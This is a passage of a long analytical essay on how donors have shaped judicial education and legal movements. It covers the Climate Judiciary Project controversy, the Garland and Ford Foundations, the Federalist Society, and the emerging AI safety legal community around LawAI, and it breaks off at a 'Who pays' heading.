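A group must list every donor who gave money for the program or for educating judges in general. If it pays for the program out of its general revenue, it only has to name itself. A foundation that gives $500,000 for judges' seminars is therefore listed on the courts' website, while one that gives the same amount for general expenses is not, even if the group spends the money on seminars.

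The duty to disclose also depends on who pays the judge's expenses. A group that supplies speakers and materials for a course at the National Judicial College, or that teaches judges online, does not have to file anything under this policy.

In explaining the policy, the conference wrote that the courts' own education agency, the Federal Judicial Center, "likely never will have sufficient resources" to meet every judge's needs. It acknowledged concerns that sponsors might influence judges through a program's content, contact with people who have cases before them, and perks, and it responded to all three by requiring disclosure. In a letter to the administrative office in January, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) complained that the courts' policies focus mainly on perks. The criticism is fair, because groups have to disclose their topics and speakers but the policy does not require anyone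 to review them.

The Committee on Codes of Conduct's *Advisory Opinion No. 67* addresses whether judges ought to attend privately funded seminars. They ordinarily may, even if the teaching favors one school of thought. But it would be improper to attend if the sponsor or a major funder has a case before the judge and the seminar deals directly with the subject of that case. Otherwise the judge should consider what kind of organization the sponsor is, whether donors control the curriculum, speakers or guest list, and whether the event is more educational than recreational. A judge who can't find out enough about the funding should not attend.

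The opinion treats many small donors as harmless because the benefit from each is too small to matter. By that test, the 105 companies behind Manne's center would have caused little concern as long as none of them gave a large share. The test makes sense if the worry is that a judge will feel grateful to a particular company, but less sense when the donors want the same thing, as companies facing antitrust suits might, because a judge could then help them all without favoring any one of them.

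A later opinion, the Committee on Codes of Conduct's *Advisory Opinion No. 116*, covers seminars by think tanks, public interest groups and others that take part in policy debates. ABA Journal's *Can judges and law clerks participate in educational seminars?* reports that the committee issued it after Democratic senators raised questions about a Heritage Foundation training program for judges' clerks. Heritage, a conservative think tank, was paying the clerks' expenses. It had also required them to keep the materials secret and to promise not to use them against its mission, but it dropped both conditions after press criticism.

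Within about a year of the new disclosure rule, Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, alleged that judges had completely ignored it. By 2023, critics were using the filings. Fix the Court (2023), a group that campaigns for stricter judicial ethics, reported that 22 judges had disclosed attending a seminar in Sarasota, Florida, on originalism, the theory that judges should follow the Constitution's original meaning. President Trump had appointed all but one of them. The group wrote to the Judicial Conference to complain about this and about seminars at luxury resorts. The conference's secretary, Mauskopf (2023), thanked the group in a two-paragraph reply and forwarded its letter to two committees.

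The policy sets no penalty for judges or groups that fail to file. The three-year limit also makes long-term research difficult. Ash and colleagues had attendance dates going back to 1976, but anyone repeating their study on today's seminars will have to save the filings before they disappear.

### The Climate Judiciary Project

The largest current dispute is over the Environmental Law Institute (ELI), a research and education group founded in 1969. ELI teaches judges about climate science while more than two dozen city and state governments are suing oil and gas companies over the costs of climate change.

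The Environmental Law Institute's Climate Judiciary Project began in 2018, in coordination with the Federal Judicial Center and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. According to the institute's *About CJP*, more than 2,000 judges had taken part by November 2025, and 24 authors had written 15 teaching modules. The project estimates it has held more than 50 events.

ELI says the project does not take part in lawsuits, coordinate with the parties or advise judges on how to rule. National and state judicial education bodies put on the events and are mainly responsible for inviting judges. Experts review each module before release. The written curriculum is public and relies on sources such as the US National Academies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

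Private donors pay for the project. The Hewlett Foundation's *Environmental Law Institute* records a one-year, $500,000 grant in January 2020, and Klingenstein's *Environmental Law Institute* lists support in 2024. ELI as a whole also takes money from energy companies and says that no funder dictates its work.

Critics have objected most to the New Venture Fund, a nonprofit that channels money from other donors. In an April letter to ELI, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) wrote that the fund appeared to have given significant amounts both to ELI and to firms involved in climate lawsuits. The Daily Signal's *PLAYING BOTH ENDS OF THE COURT?* makes a similar complaint and points to Mark Recktenwald, the chief justice of Hawaii, who spoke in December 2022 at an ELI event on hurricanes and related litigation. About a year later, his court allowed Honolulu's suit against ExxonMobil, Chevron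 and other companies to proceed.

The order of events does not show that ELI influenced the ruling, but it does show a limit of the federal rules. They do not bind state judges, who are hearing several of these suits. Even for federal judges, *Advisory Opinion No. 67* expressly leaves out payments to speakers.

### The climate chapter in the judges' manual

On December 31, 2025, the Federal Judicial Center released a new edition of its *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which judges and clerks consult when assessing expert testimony. The center produces the manual with the National Academies, and it is not part of ELI's seminars. The new edition was the first in 15 years and ran to 1,682 pages, ProPublica reported. More than 90 of those pages dealt with climate science, including attribution science, the methods scientists use to estimate how much climate change contributed to a particular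 storm or heat wave.

Jessica Wentz, a lawyer at Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, and Radley Horton, a Columbia climate scientist, wrote the chapter. On January 29, 2026, Republican state attorneys general wrote to the center's director to protest. On February 2, more than 20 of them asked Congress to include the manual in the House Judiciary Committee's existing investigation of ELI.

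They objected partly to conflicts of interest. The chapter thanked Michael Burger, the Sabin Center's executive director, who also has a position at Sher Edling, the law firm that represents Honolulu. They also objected to the content. Michael Williams, West Virginia's solicitor general, argued that the chapter treated certain questions as settled while the parties were still litigating them. A judge who reads in the courts' own manual that a method is sound may give less weight to a defense expert who attacks it.

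On February 6 the center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, told West Virginia's attorney general, J.B. McCuskey, that the center had removed the chapter, which had been out for 37 days.

Wentz and Horton replied that scientists, judges and staff of both institutions had reviewed the chapter and that it met the same standards as every other chapter. Wentz said she had never been a witness or a lawyer in a climate case. She also said that none of the major lawsuits she knew of disputed the science of warming, because they were about the companies' responsibility for it.

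Wentz's answer is convincing about warming but less so about attribution. Multnomah County in Oregon is suing oil and gas companies for $51 billion, alleging that they contributed to a heat wave that killed 69 people in 2021. To decide that case, a court may well have to consider how much climate change worsened the heat wave. *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) describes attribution as an emerging field, but one that can measure such effects. Still, the manual also covers DNA identification and epidemiology, which lawyers also dispute in court. Judges need help with scientific methods mainly when the parties disagree about them. The link to Burger was a good reason to check the chapter, but thanking a litigator doesn't show that the chapter is mistaken.

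The National Academies kept their own copy of the climate chapter online for a time. In April 2026 the Oversight Project, a conservative investigative group, accused them and the Federal Judicial Center of using their nonpartisan reputation to favor one side in climate cases, according to the National Law Review's *The Venerable Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence Becomes Engulfed in Controversy* (2026). President Trump called the climate guidance "biased," "fraudulent" and "misleading". Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual* reports that the National Academy of Sciences later took the chapter down as well, pending an independent review. The academy attributed the review to questions about how the chapter had been developed and did not say that the science was wrong.

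### The House investigation

The House Judiciary Committee (2025), which has a Republican majority, began investigating ELI's seminars with a letter on August 29, four months before the manual came out. The committee says it has since reviewed more than 15,000 pages of documents and questioned people involved in the project under oath.

The House Judiciary Committee's *How Radical Environmental Special Interests Manipulate the Federal Judiciary* (2026), an interim staff report released around the start of October, makes four main charges:

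- The project sought out judges likely to hear climate cases, and looked for places "where climate impacts would be significant" because it expected more cases there.
- Its founder wrote in a private email that its work could "make a great difference in the final outcome of cases."
- It has no formal conflict-of-interest policy. The founder and senior staff decide whether an author or speaker is neutral enough.
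- Michael Wehner, a government laboratory scientist who contributed to the project, gave an unpublished training document on attribution science to a lawyer for Multnomah County while the county's case was under way.

The committee's Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet held a hearing on November 19. The advance notice, *A Climate of Bias* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026), stated several of these charges as facts. The two witnesses it listed, McCuskey and Michael Toth of the Civitas Institute at the University of Texas, were both critics. Toth had argued in *Climate litigation and the campaign to influence the judiciary* (2026) that the project's documents were skewed toward "the plaintiff's side".

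ELI denies trying to influence any case. It says that courts face more than two thousand cases involving climate law, policy or science, on subjects such as insurance, permits and land use. It says only a few dozen of these are suits against fossil fuel companies. A judge deciding whether an insurer must pay for flood damage may need the same basic science as a judge hearing one of those suits. ELI's spokesman told Fox News that the project had not coordinated with Roger Worthington, one of Multnomah County's lawyers.

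Worthington's website had displayed a prepublication version of one of the project's modules. Chevron cited this in a court motion in September 2025 but did not raise it at a hearing the next month, according to E&E News' *Republicans haul Oregon climate lawyer before Congress*. Worthington said the court had refused Chevron's request to question him under oath. In May 2026, the House committee summoned him to testify.

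Defenders also point to the other side's connections. *Fossil fuel industry engaged in ‘judicial influence,’ climate lawyers tell Republicans* (Clark, 2026) reports that one law firm told the committee that oil and gas lawyers sit on ELI's board and help it raise money. The American Energy Institute, a think tank that supports fossil fuels, had earlier published a report attacking the project. According to EHN's *Leonard Leo’s group criticizes efforts to educate judges on climate issues*, a public relations firm chaired by Leonard Leo edited and promoted that report. Leo is known for his role in making the federal courts more conservative.

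The founder's email is the most damaging evidence, even considering that opponents chose the quotation. ELI says it only wants judges to be well informed, but the founder evidently hoped that informed judges would decide some cases differently. Manne's center had the same problem, because it made larger claims about its course to supporters than to judges.

The charge about choosing judges is harder to assess, because ELI could influence who attended by choosing the location, even if it left the invitations to its partners. The Wehner document shows that one contributor helped one side, which a conflict-of-interest policy might have prevented. It doesn't show that ELI knew, and none of this evidence establishes that the project taught judges anything false.

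### How the climate courses compare with Manne's

Manne's corporate donors, many of them regular parties in federal cases, had a more direct financial interest in the courts than ELI's known donors do. The Hewlett Foundation would neither pay nor collect damages if a climate suit succeeded. But a foundation can still want courts to do what Congress will not. The committee quotes a project document that says "real government action" on climate change "might still be derived from court decisions". If the New Venture Fund did support both ELI and plaintiffs' lawyers, its interest in these cases was more direct than Hewlett's. Even then, *Advisory Opinion No. 67* might not cover the fund, because the opinion's test is whether a funder is a party or an attorney, and paying an attorney does not make a funder either one.

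The climate curriculum bears more directly on particular cases than Manne's did. His judges learned about supply and demand, which might come up in any commercial case and could help either side. A module on attribution addresses a question that climate plaintiffs may need to win. The defendant companies' lawyers can't cross-examine a seminar speaker as they could an expert in court. Publishing the modules at least lets them read what the judge was taught and respond to it.

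Economics and climate science also differ in what a judge can use them for. Both had wide support in their own disciplines when the courses began, but law and economics also offered a view of what the law should aim for, which a judge could apply to labor, pollution and antitrust cases. Climate science can show that emissions made a heat wave hotter, but not whether an oil company should pay. The climate courses should therefore do less to change a judge's general outlook, although they might matter more in a small number of very large cases.

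Nobody has measured the effect of ELI's events on judges as Ash and colleagues did for the Manne institute. The number of federal judges who attended is also uncertain. By April 2026 ELI had given the House committee the names of 121 federal judges, covering attendance at seven of 24 events. If the other events drew similar numbers, total attendance would be about 400, counting repeat attendees each time. By comparison, Manne's course reached almost half of the federal judiciary.

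The two programs faced very different politics. Manne's course continued for 18 years after the *Washington Post* published its list of donors. ELI's critics hold power in Congress and the White House and have an immediate reason to act. *He sued the oil industry for $51B* (Clark, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) reported in July that Republicans in both chambers had introduced bills to end the climate lawsuits, and that the Justice Department had sued Hawaii and Michigan, without success, to block theirs. The Supreme Court was due to hear the industry's challenge in the fall. Worthington accused the House committee of "throwing Big Oil a bone". Darrell Issa, who chairs the subcommittee on courts, rejected the accusation and said that lawmakers wanted the truth.

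The committee has found weaknesses in how ELI handles conflicts of interest. The federal rules it criticizes apply equally to the originalism seminars in Florida, but the November 19 hearing was about environmental groups.

### Who teaches judges about AI

Public agencies, companies and philanthropies have paid for material that teaches judges about AI. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which helped start the climate project, published a set of papers on AI for judges in 2022 with support from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The Federal Judicial Center's new manual also has a chapter on AI, which remained after the attorneys general's campaign.

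State judges can get guidance and training from the National Center for State Courts, which works on AI with the Thomson Reuters Institute. The institute's parent company, Thomson Reuters, sells AI research tools to lawyers and courts, and it sued a start-up, Ross Intelligence, for using its legal database to develop a competing product. That case is in federal court, while the program mainly serves state judges. Still, a company with an interest in AI law is helping to teach judges about AI, much as companies with an interest in antitrust law once paid for Manne's courses.

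At least one think tank started with money from a major funder of AI safety work has published material on AI for judges. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It studies technology and national security in general, and is not an AI safety law group. In 2021 it published a framework on AI for judges by James Baker, Laurie Hobart and Matthew Mittelsteadt. Baker had been chief judge of the highest military appeals court. In 2023 the Federal Judicial Center published an introduction to AI for federal judges by the same three authors.

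LawAI and similar groups do not appear to run courses for judges. If one of them invited federal judges to a seminar and paid for their travel, it would have to name any donor who gave money for that purpose. If it only wrote materials for the Federal Judicial Center, it would not have to file anything under the seminar policy. Either activity could draw questions from Congress, since the subcommittee that held the hearing on climate seminars is also responsible for AI.

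## Other legal fields that foundations paid for

American donors funded other legal movements besides law and economics, some of them earlier and at least one more expensive. Donors on the left had already backed lawsuits over civil rights, poverty and the environment, and conservatives built the Federalist Society partly in response. Donors also funded a movement to modernize the law of poor countries, which faltered within about ten years. They mostly ignored critical legal studies, a radical movement in the same law schools where law and economics was spreading.

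### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

In 1920 Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate, refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he thought private property was the main cause of unhappiness. Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept the money and give it away. The Garland Fund opened in 1922 and grew to almost $2 million during the stock market boom (Witt 2022, *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*). Its directors were mostly socialists, labor organizers and liberals, and they spent most of the money on radical newspapers, workers' colleges and other labor causes.

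The Fund also supported the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which at the time campaigned mainly against lynching. The first grants, in 1922 and 1923, paid about $3,400 for newspaper advertisements backing a federal anti-lynching bill, which passed the House but failed in the Senate. In 1930 the directors voted 6–5 to give the NAACP $100,000 for lawsuits against segregation. But the Wall Street crash had ruined the Fund's investments, and the NAACP received only about $30,000. Its lawyers continued the campaign until the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954).

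In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued that the Fund had used its money to turn the NAACP away from fighting racial violence and toward education. She called this "movement capture." She coded the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and found that racial violence received the most attention every year until 1931, when attention to education rose sharply.

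Letters and memos show how lynching dropped out of the plan. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the Fund's only Black director, sent the other directors five recommendations, starting with more money against lynching and ending with equal school funding. In 1929 the Fund stopped accepting outside applications and began designing its own projects. Johnson and two white directors, the lawyer Morris Ernst and the editor Lewis Gannett, proposed about $300,000 for civil rights, including $10,000 for lynching. A year later the board approved a $100,000 plan that covered schools, railroad cars, juries and housing, but not lynching. While Ernst was pressing the NAACP's Walter White for a budget, White promised, "I will give you what you want," and asked him to be specific.

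The historian John Fabian Witt answers that the NAACP also influenced the Fund. Many of the Fund's directors distrusted courts and wanted to pay for labor organizing, and Baldwin opposed the 1930 grant. W.E.B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, had asked the Fund in 1924 for money to study Black schools in the South. Johnson and White then persuaded skeptical directors that better schools would help Black workers organize. Witt once concluded that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund, but in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (Witt 2025) he prefers the term "mutual remaking", meaning that labor and civil rights groups changed one another.

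Witt also points out that the lawsuits took only 3 percent of the Fund's money. That share is a poor measure of the Fund's power over the NAACP, which depended on how badly the NAACP needed the grant. According to Francis, no foundation or individual had given the NAACP as much as $1,000 before the Fund did, and the NAACP's legal defense fund held $1,068 in 1924. A grant of $30,000 was therefore enormous for the NAACP, even though it was small for the Fund.

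Francis's count of the minutes is weaker evidence than it looks, because a board that has just won a large grant for school lawsuits will discuss schools more, no matter who chose the subject. NAACP leaders also believed that the advertisements had sharply reduced lynching by the mid-1920s, which gave them another reason to turn to other work. In the letters she quotes from March 1930, White complains about vague requests for cost figures but does not ask Ernst to put lynching back. The contrast between Johnson's list of 1924 and the plan of 1930 is stronger evidence, as is Johnson's private advice to White that Ernst probably wanted the "legalistic" plans included, "but you ought to make ours."

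The Fund clearly influenced which of the NAACP's aims received money. Whether that counts as capture depends on the definition. Francis at one point defines it as funders using their influence "in an effort to shape the agenda" of vulnerable organizations, which would cover almost any grant with a stated purpose. Her stronger claim is that the NAACP's leaders would have kept racial violence at the center of their work if the money had come without conditions. That seems likely for 1924 but uncertain for 1930. She acknowledges that the NAACP kept lobbying Congress against lynching, though on a smaller scale.

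Historians also disagree about what the school lawsuits were for. Nathan Margold, a lawyer the NAACP hired with the Fund's money, advised in a 1931 report against suing for equal funding one district at a time, because that would have meant thousands of cases and officials could have returned to unequal funding after each one. If Black and white children attended the same schools, officials would find it harder to shortchange the Black children. Risa Goluboff (2025), in *Putting labor, civil rights, and civil liberties at the center*, recalls that she once used Margold's report mainly as evidence that the NAACP cared little about Black workers. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, reads the report as a plan to move tax money into Black communities.

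No one can know whether *Brown* would have happened without the Fund, whose money ran out long before 1954, though Francis writes that it would not have. The legal scholar Derrick Bell argued in 1980 that the Court ruled as it did because desegregation had come to serve white Americans' interests, partly because segregation embarrassed the United States in the Cold War. Witt replies that the NAACP's leaders had been looking for such common interests since the 1920s. Mary Dudziak (2025), in *What Money Can Do*, gives more weight to mass protest and hopes that today's wealthy will not treat the Fund as a template.

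### Ford's lawyers

The Ford Foundation had far more money than Garland and used it to build dozens of organizations. In 1962 it gave $2.6 million to set up offices to defend poor people accused of crimes, a few months before the Supreme Court ruled that such defendants had a right to a lawyer. In 1967 it began long-term support for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which had grown out of the school lawsuits. It then helped start similar groups for Mexican Americans, Native Americans and Puerto Ricans. Ford spent $18 million on civil rights litigation groups between 1967 and 1975, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ethnic Rights Lawsuits*.

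Ford modeled the new groups on the Legal Defense Fund, but not all of them shared its aims. John Echohawk, director of the Native American Rights Fund, said that "equality and civil rights were not at the top of our agenda" because his group was defending treaties and tribal governments. The quotation comes from the Ford Foundation (2000), which had an interest in presenting itself as a donor that listened. But the Native American Rights Fund later won major cases on tribal powers, land and water, so sharing a donor and a method did not force every group to adopt the same agenda.

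Ford next applied the model to the environment, beginning with a $100,000 grant to an Audubon Society fund for lawsuits over the pesticide DDT, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. Between 1967 and 1971, lawyers and scientists founded the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and several similar groups. *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (2015) describes them as funded mostly by Ford. The groups delayed the Alaska oil pipeline for more than three years, stopped a Disney resort in the Sierra Nevada and helped remove DDT from the American market.

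Smaller foundations sometimes took the first risk, before Ford. According to *Public interest law* (1976), the Center for Law and Social Policy in Washington began with grants from smaller foundations and received its large Ford grant a year later, after winning early rulings on the pipeline and DDT.

A 1975 survey of 86 public interest law groups found that they employed 589 lawyers. They had received $61 million from donors in five years, more than half of it from Ford, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Invents Advocacy Philanthropy*. Ford's share was worth more than $90 million in 1990 prices, so Ford probably spent more on these groups in five years than Olin spent on law and economics in twenty-five.

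### Safeguards and their price

Ford had reasons to be careful. In 1969 Congress, partly angered by Ford's political grants, taxed foundations and tightened the limits on what they could fund. In 1970 the Internal Revenue Service briefly stopped granting tax exemptions to new public interest law firms. Ford wanted the firms it funded to have boards of respected lawyers and committees that approved cases before filing. It also took advice from four former presidents of the American Bar Association, the main national organization of lawyers.

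These safeguards made the firms harder to attack, but they also gave senior members of the profession a veto over cases that might have embarrassed them. According to the Institute for Research on Poverty, Joel Handler and his coauthors found that some of the firms set out to help the "little person" but ended up concentrating on the failings of federal agencies. The committees may have encouraged this shift. Congress also encouraged it by passing more than a dozen major environmental laws in the 1970s, which gave agencies many more duties they could fail to carry out.

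Tax law may have favored lawsuits too. The law professor David Pozen suggests that changes since 1969 have pushed foundations toward litigation and away from other strategies. Witt doubts this because he thinks a movement needs its strategies in fixed proportions, as a pie crust needs flour and butter. If flour gets cheaper, the cook makes more pie with the same recipe. This comparison works only if everyone in the movement agrees on the mix of strategies, and Witt concedes that tax incentives can strengthen one side when a movement is divided. The Garland Fund's 6–5 vote suggests that such divisions are common.

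Court doctrine also changed, though not always as the lawyers hoped. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled against the Sierra Club but accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife could give people who used the area grounds to sue. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council lost *Chevron*, in which the Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Environmental groups later relied on that rule. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, in cases brought by lawyers from conservative and libertarian groups that donors had also funded.

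### Law-school clinics

Ford's money changed law schools at least as much as it changed the courts. In 1959 Ford began paying for law school clinics, where students represent real clients under a professor's supervision. In 1968 William Pincus, a Ford officer, left to run the new Council on Legal Education for Professional Responsibility, which Ford supported. In interviews recorded by the Catholic University of America, one of his former colleagues says Ford gave the council $10 million over ten years, and another says $12 million.

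Law professors had worried about foundation money. The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes one of them, Phillip Mechem, warning in 1958 that "the power to pay means power to control". Pincus did require clinics to give academic credit and to discuss the students' experience in class. He wanted a change as large as the one that followed the Flexner report of 1910, which led medical schools to train students in hospitals.

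The number of law schools giving credit for clinical work rose from 12 in 1968 to 125 in 1972, out of 147, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Law School Clinics Institutionalize Political Activism*. The Roundtable disapproves of the clinics' politics, so it had no reason to make Ford look good. Students were also demanding work closer to their ideals, so it is hard to say how much of the increase Ford caused. But clinics are expensive, and few schools would have opened them so quickly without help. Schools later paid for most of the clinics themselves. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Ford did as much as any other institution to shape the modern American law school.

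The Ford Foundation cut back its support for public interest law firms in 1979, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Environmental Complex*. The large environmental groups survived on members' dues and gifts from other foundations.

### The conservative response and the Federalist Society

In 1971 Lewis Powell, who later wrote the *Sylvania* opinion, urged the US Chamber of Commerce to use the courts as liberal groups were doing. Two years later, former members of Governor Reagan's staff in California founded the Pacific Legal Foundation with business support. Other groups followed around the country, copying the form of Ford's firms. In 1980 Michael Horowitz, a lawyer writing for the conservative Scaife Foundation, harshly criticized these groups. He thought they depended too much on local businesses, which often wanted a subsidy or a favorable regulation more than a free market,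 and did little to attract able young lawyers.

Conservative and libertarian students at Yale and Chicago founded the Federalist Society in 1982. Its early funders included the Institute for Educational Affairs, a small conservative grantmaker, and Olin, which gave roughly $5.5 million over two decades. The money paid for student chapters, visiting speakers, debates and an annual convention.

The society does not bring lawsuits, endorse candidates, or take official positions on legal questions, so libertarians who would legalize drugs can belong alongside social conservatives who would not. It teaches no single method, although many members favor originalism. Mainly, it helps people get to know one another. A student who joins a chapter at 23 meets judges who hire clerks, and later officials who hire lawyers. Twenty years later, dozens of people in the network know how that student thinks,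 and a president who wants a judge whose views will not change after appointment can ask them.

The Federalist Society influenced doctrine by helping presidents choose judges whose views they already knew, whereas Manne's course tried to change the views of judges who already had life tenure. Reagan's administration hired several of the society's founders. In 2016 Leonard Leo, then its executive vice president, helped Donald Trump draw up lists of possible Supreme Court nominees, and Trump appointed three justices in his first term. He would have appointed conservatives anyway, but the society influenced which ones he chose.

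The Federalist Society's approach has limits. In May 2025, after a court ruled against his tariffs, Trump complained that the society had given him bad advice on judges. The approach is also not enough by itself. Liberals founded the American Constitution Society in 2001 on much the same plan, but it has never had a comparable role in choosing judges.

### Law and development

In the 1960s, American lawyers tried to export their legal system because they believed that modern laws and better-trained lawyers would help poor countries become richer and more democratic. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the Ford Foundation paid for this work, so a large part of the money was public. They supported a center in Rio de Janeiro that retrained Brazilian law teachers to use cases and problems instead of lectures. USAID also gave Yale about $1 million for research on law and modernization.

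David Trubek had worked for USAID in Brazil and then run the Yale program. In 1974 he and Marc Galanter declared the field in crisis in *Scholars in Self-Estrangement*. They argued that it rested on an idealized picture of the United States, in which the state makes rules on behalf of all its citizens, independent courts apply them equally and most people obey. Many of the countries receiving help had military governments, weak courts and extreme inequality. A better-trained lawyer there might only serve the government or a rich landowner more effectively. The title refers to scholars who kept doing their work after they had stopped believing it did any good.

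Trubek and Galanter had taken part in the programs, which makes their doubts hard to dismiss. Their article may have hastened the decline it described, because donors were already losing interest. In the 1990s, the World Bank and others revived the idea, spending much larger sums on courts and legal reform abroad.

Ford continued to support legal work in poor or repressive countries, and came to rely on local organizations and follow their lead, a strategy it describes as "born of early experience". In South Africa, lawyers it supported won cases against apartheid laws in the state's own courts. These wins are evidence against the bleakest reading of Trubek and Galanter, that law reform under an unjust government only strengthens that government. However, South Africa's courts had kept some independence, and the South African lawyers had chosen the cases themselves.

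### Critical legal studies

Trubek also helped organize the first Conference on Critical Legal Studies, in Wisconsin in 1977. Members of the movement argued that legal rules are loose enough to support opposite results in most hard cases, so judges' decisions depend on politics while appearing neutral. The movement had no funder comparable to the Olin Foundation and no organizer comparable to Henry Manne. Law schools supported it indirectly by paying professors' salaries, and members kept in touch through conferences and a newsletter.

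This was enough for about ten years. The movement had tenured professors at Harvard, including Duncan Kennedy and Roberto Unger, and it alarmed its opponents so much that Olin started its program there in 1985, partly as a counterweight. By the early 1990s the movement had faded as an organized effort. Its ideas survived in feminist legal theory and critical race theory (the study of how law maintains racial inequality), but courts hardly used them.

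More money would have kept critical legal studies going longer and perhaps produced more professors, but it would probably not have produced much doctrine. The movement competed with law and economics for the same students in the same years, and only law and economics had rich donors. But law and economics also gave judges tests they could use to decide cases, such as B < PL, under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Critical legal studies argued that the law permits either result. A judge who agrees still has to choose one, and can't say in the opinion that the law allowed both. Law and economics also had clients, since companies would pay for an economist's testimony.

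### What the successes shared

| Field | Who paid, and how much | What the money bought | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACP school lawsuits | Garland Fund, about $30,000 | A legal plan and lawsuits | *Brown* in 1954, after two decades of other support |
| Public interest law | Ford, more than $30 million in five years | Law firms and their staff | Lasting organizations, court victories, conservative imitators |
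| Law-school clinics | Ford, $10–12 million from 1968 | Courses with real clients | Clinics at most law schools within four years |
| Federalist Society | Olin, about $5.5 million, and others | Chapters, debates, meetings | A strong role in choosing judges |
| Law and economics | Olin, about $70 million, and others | Posts, research, courses | A standard subject, with most effect on antitrust |
| Law and development | USAID and Ford, at least $1 million at Yale alone | Research and training abroad | Crisis by 1974, revival in the 1990s |
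| Critical legal studies | Little foundation money | Mostly conferences | Influence on scholars, very little on courts |

Grant size does not explain the results. The smallest sum in the table helped start one of the century's most famous lawsuits, and Olin spent far less on the Federalist Society than on law and economics.

In the successful cases, capable people usually had a plan before a large donor got involved, as Manne and the founders of the Federalist Society did. The school lawsuits are a partial exception, because the donor helped write the plan. Law and development, an unsuccessful case, also fits the pattern, since Americans designed much of it for countries that had not asked for it.

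The successful fields also found other funders. Law schools took over the clinics, members supported the environmental groups, and companies hired economists. Each field needed people in power who could use its work. Congress gave environmental lawyers statutes to enforce, and Republican presidents wanted judges whom the Federalist Society could vouch for. Donors have little control over whether this kind of support exists, and it can disappear. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) observes that over the past year, appeals based on research have had little effect on policymakers and judges with firm ideological views.

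Seven cases cannot prove that any of these conditions caused success. They are in the table because they are famous, and people seldom write histories of programs that failed quietly. The Garland Fund shows how misleading this selection can be. Its directors gave $55,000 to a socialist newspaper that closed within months, lost almost $40,000 in bail when labor organizers fled to the Soviet Union, and paid for a series of failed strikes. Witt thinks perhaps most of the Fund's projects failed. The same donor and much the same board chose both those projects and the school lawsuits, which the directors came within one vote of rejecting in 1930.

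## Who makes up the AI safety legal community and who funds it

LawAI is at the center of the AI safety legal community. Other members work for smaller groups, AI policy organizations or law schools. One of their main concerns is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In about six years they have built summer courses, fellowships and a network of sympathetic professors, as Manne did in the 1970s.

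### From a student group to a think tank

LawAI grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. For years, its members saw little use for lawyers. *Existential Advocacy* (2024), a study of the community by University of Denver law professor John Bliss, reports that law students in the movement used to be told to take well-paid jobs and donate their earnings. One person described the old attitude to Bliss as "litigation is useless, law is useless."

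The Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), came out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. The institute's entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, dates the idea for a legal research project to 2018. Christoph Winter, LawAI's founder and director, dates the early discussions to 2019. Students and a visiting professor at Harvard set up the project as a charity in 2020. In its first year it wrote a research agenda and began recruiting young lawyers through summer fellowships and talks. In its second it turned to advising policymakers. It later hired a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer to bring test cases, but they soon moved toward advising on legislation and regulation.

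The project was still publishing under its old name in November 2023 but was recruiting as LawAI by February 2024. Its stated purpose changed too. The EA Forum entry says the project aims to "mitigate existential risk and promote the flourishing of future generations." LawAI now describes its mission as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law in the age of AI." A legislator of either party could accept the newer wording, but readers learn less from it about why the founders chose the subject.

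According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025, mostly in Washington and in Cambridge, England. One team works on US law, drafting model legislation and briefing congressional staff. A second is writing a commentary on the parts of the European Union's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. A third, called Legal Frontiers, develops ideas for AI more capable than today's. Its main project is "law-following AI", meaning AI agents designed to refuse illegal actions.

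### Smaller groups and affiliated professors

The Vista Institute for AI Policy supports academic work on AI law and policy. Law professors run the Center for Law and AI Risk, which encourages legal scholarship on AI safety. One of the center's directors, Peter Salib of the University of Houston, is also a visiting senior fellow at LawAI.

It is common for people in this community to belong to more than one organization. LawAI's affiliates include professors at Pennsylvania, Fordham, Alabama, Texas and several other American law schools. Other affiliates work at GovAI, a research center on AI governance, and at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and has given LawAI a small grant. The overlap helps ideas spread quickly between the groups, but it also means there are fewer independent voices than the number of organizations suggests.

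Three LawAI events in 2025 brought together more than 200 participants. At one, students, practicing lawyers and academics spent five days at a conference center in Airlie, Virginia, where the speakers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The others were a two-day workshop on law-following AI at Christ's College, Cambridge, and a four-day forum on EU law. Manne's summer institutes also built friendships, but they started from general economics, whereas LawAI's events start from the legal problems its staff want people to work on.

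### Who pays

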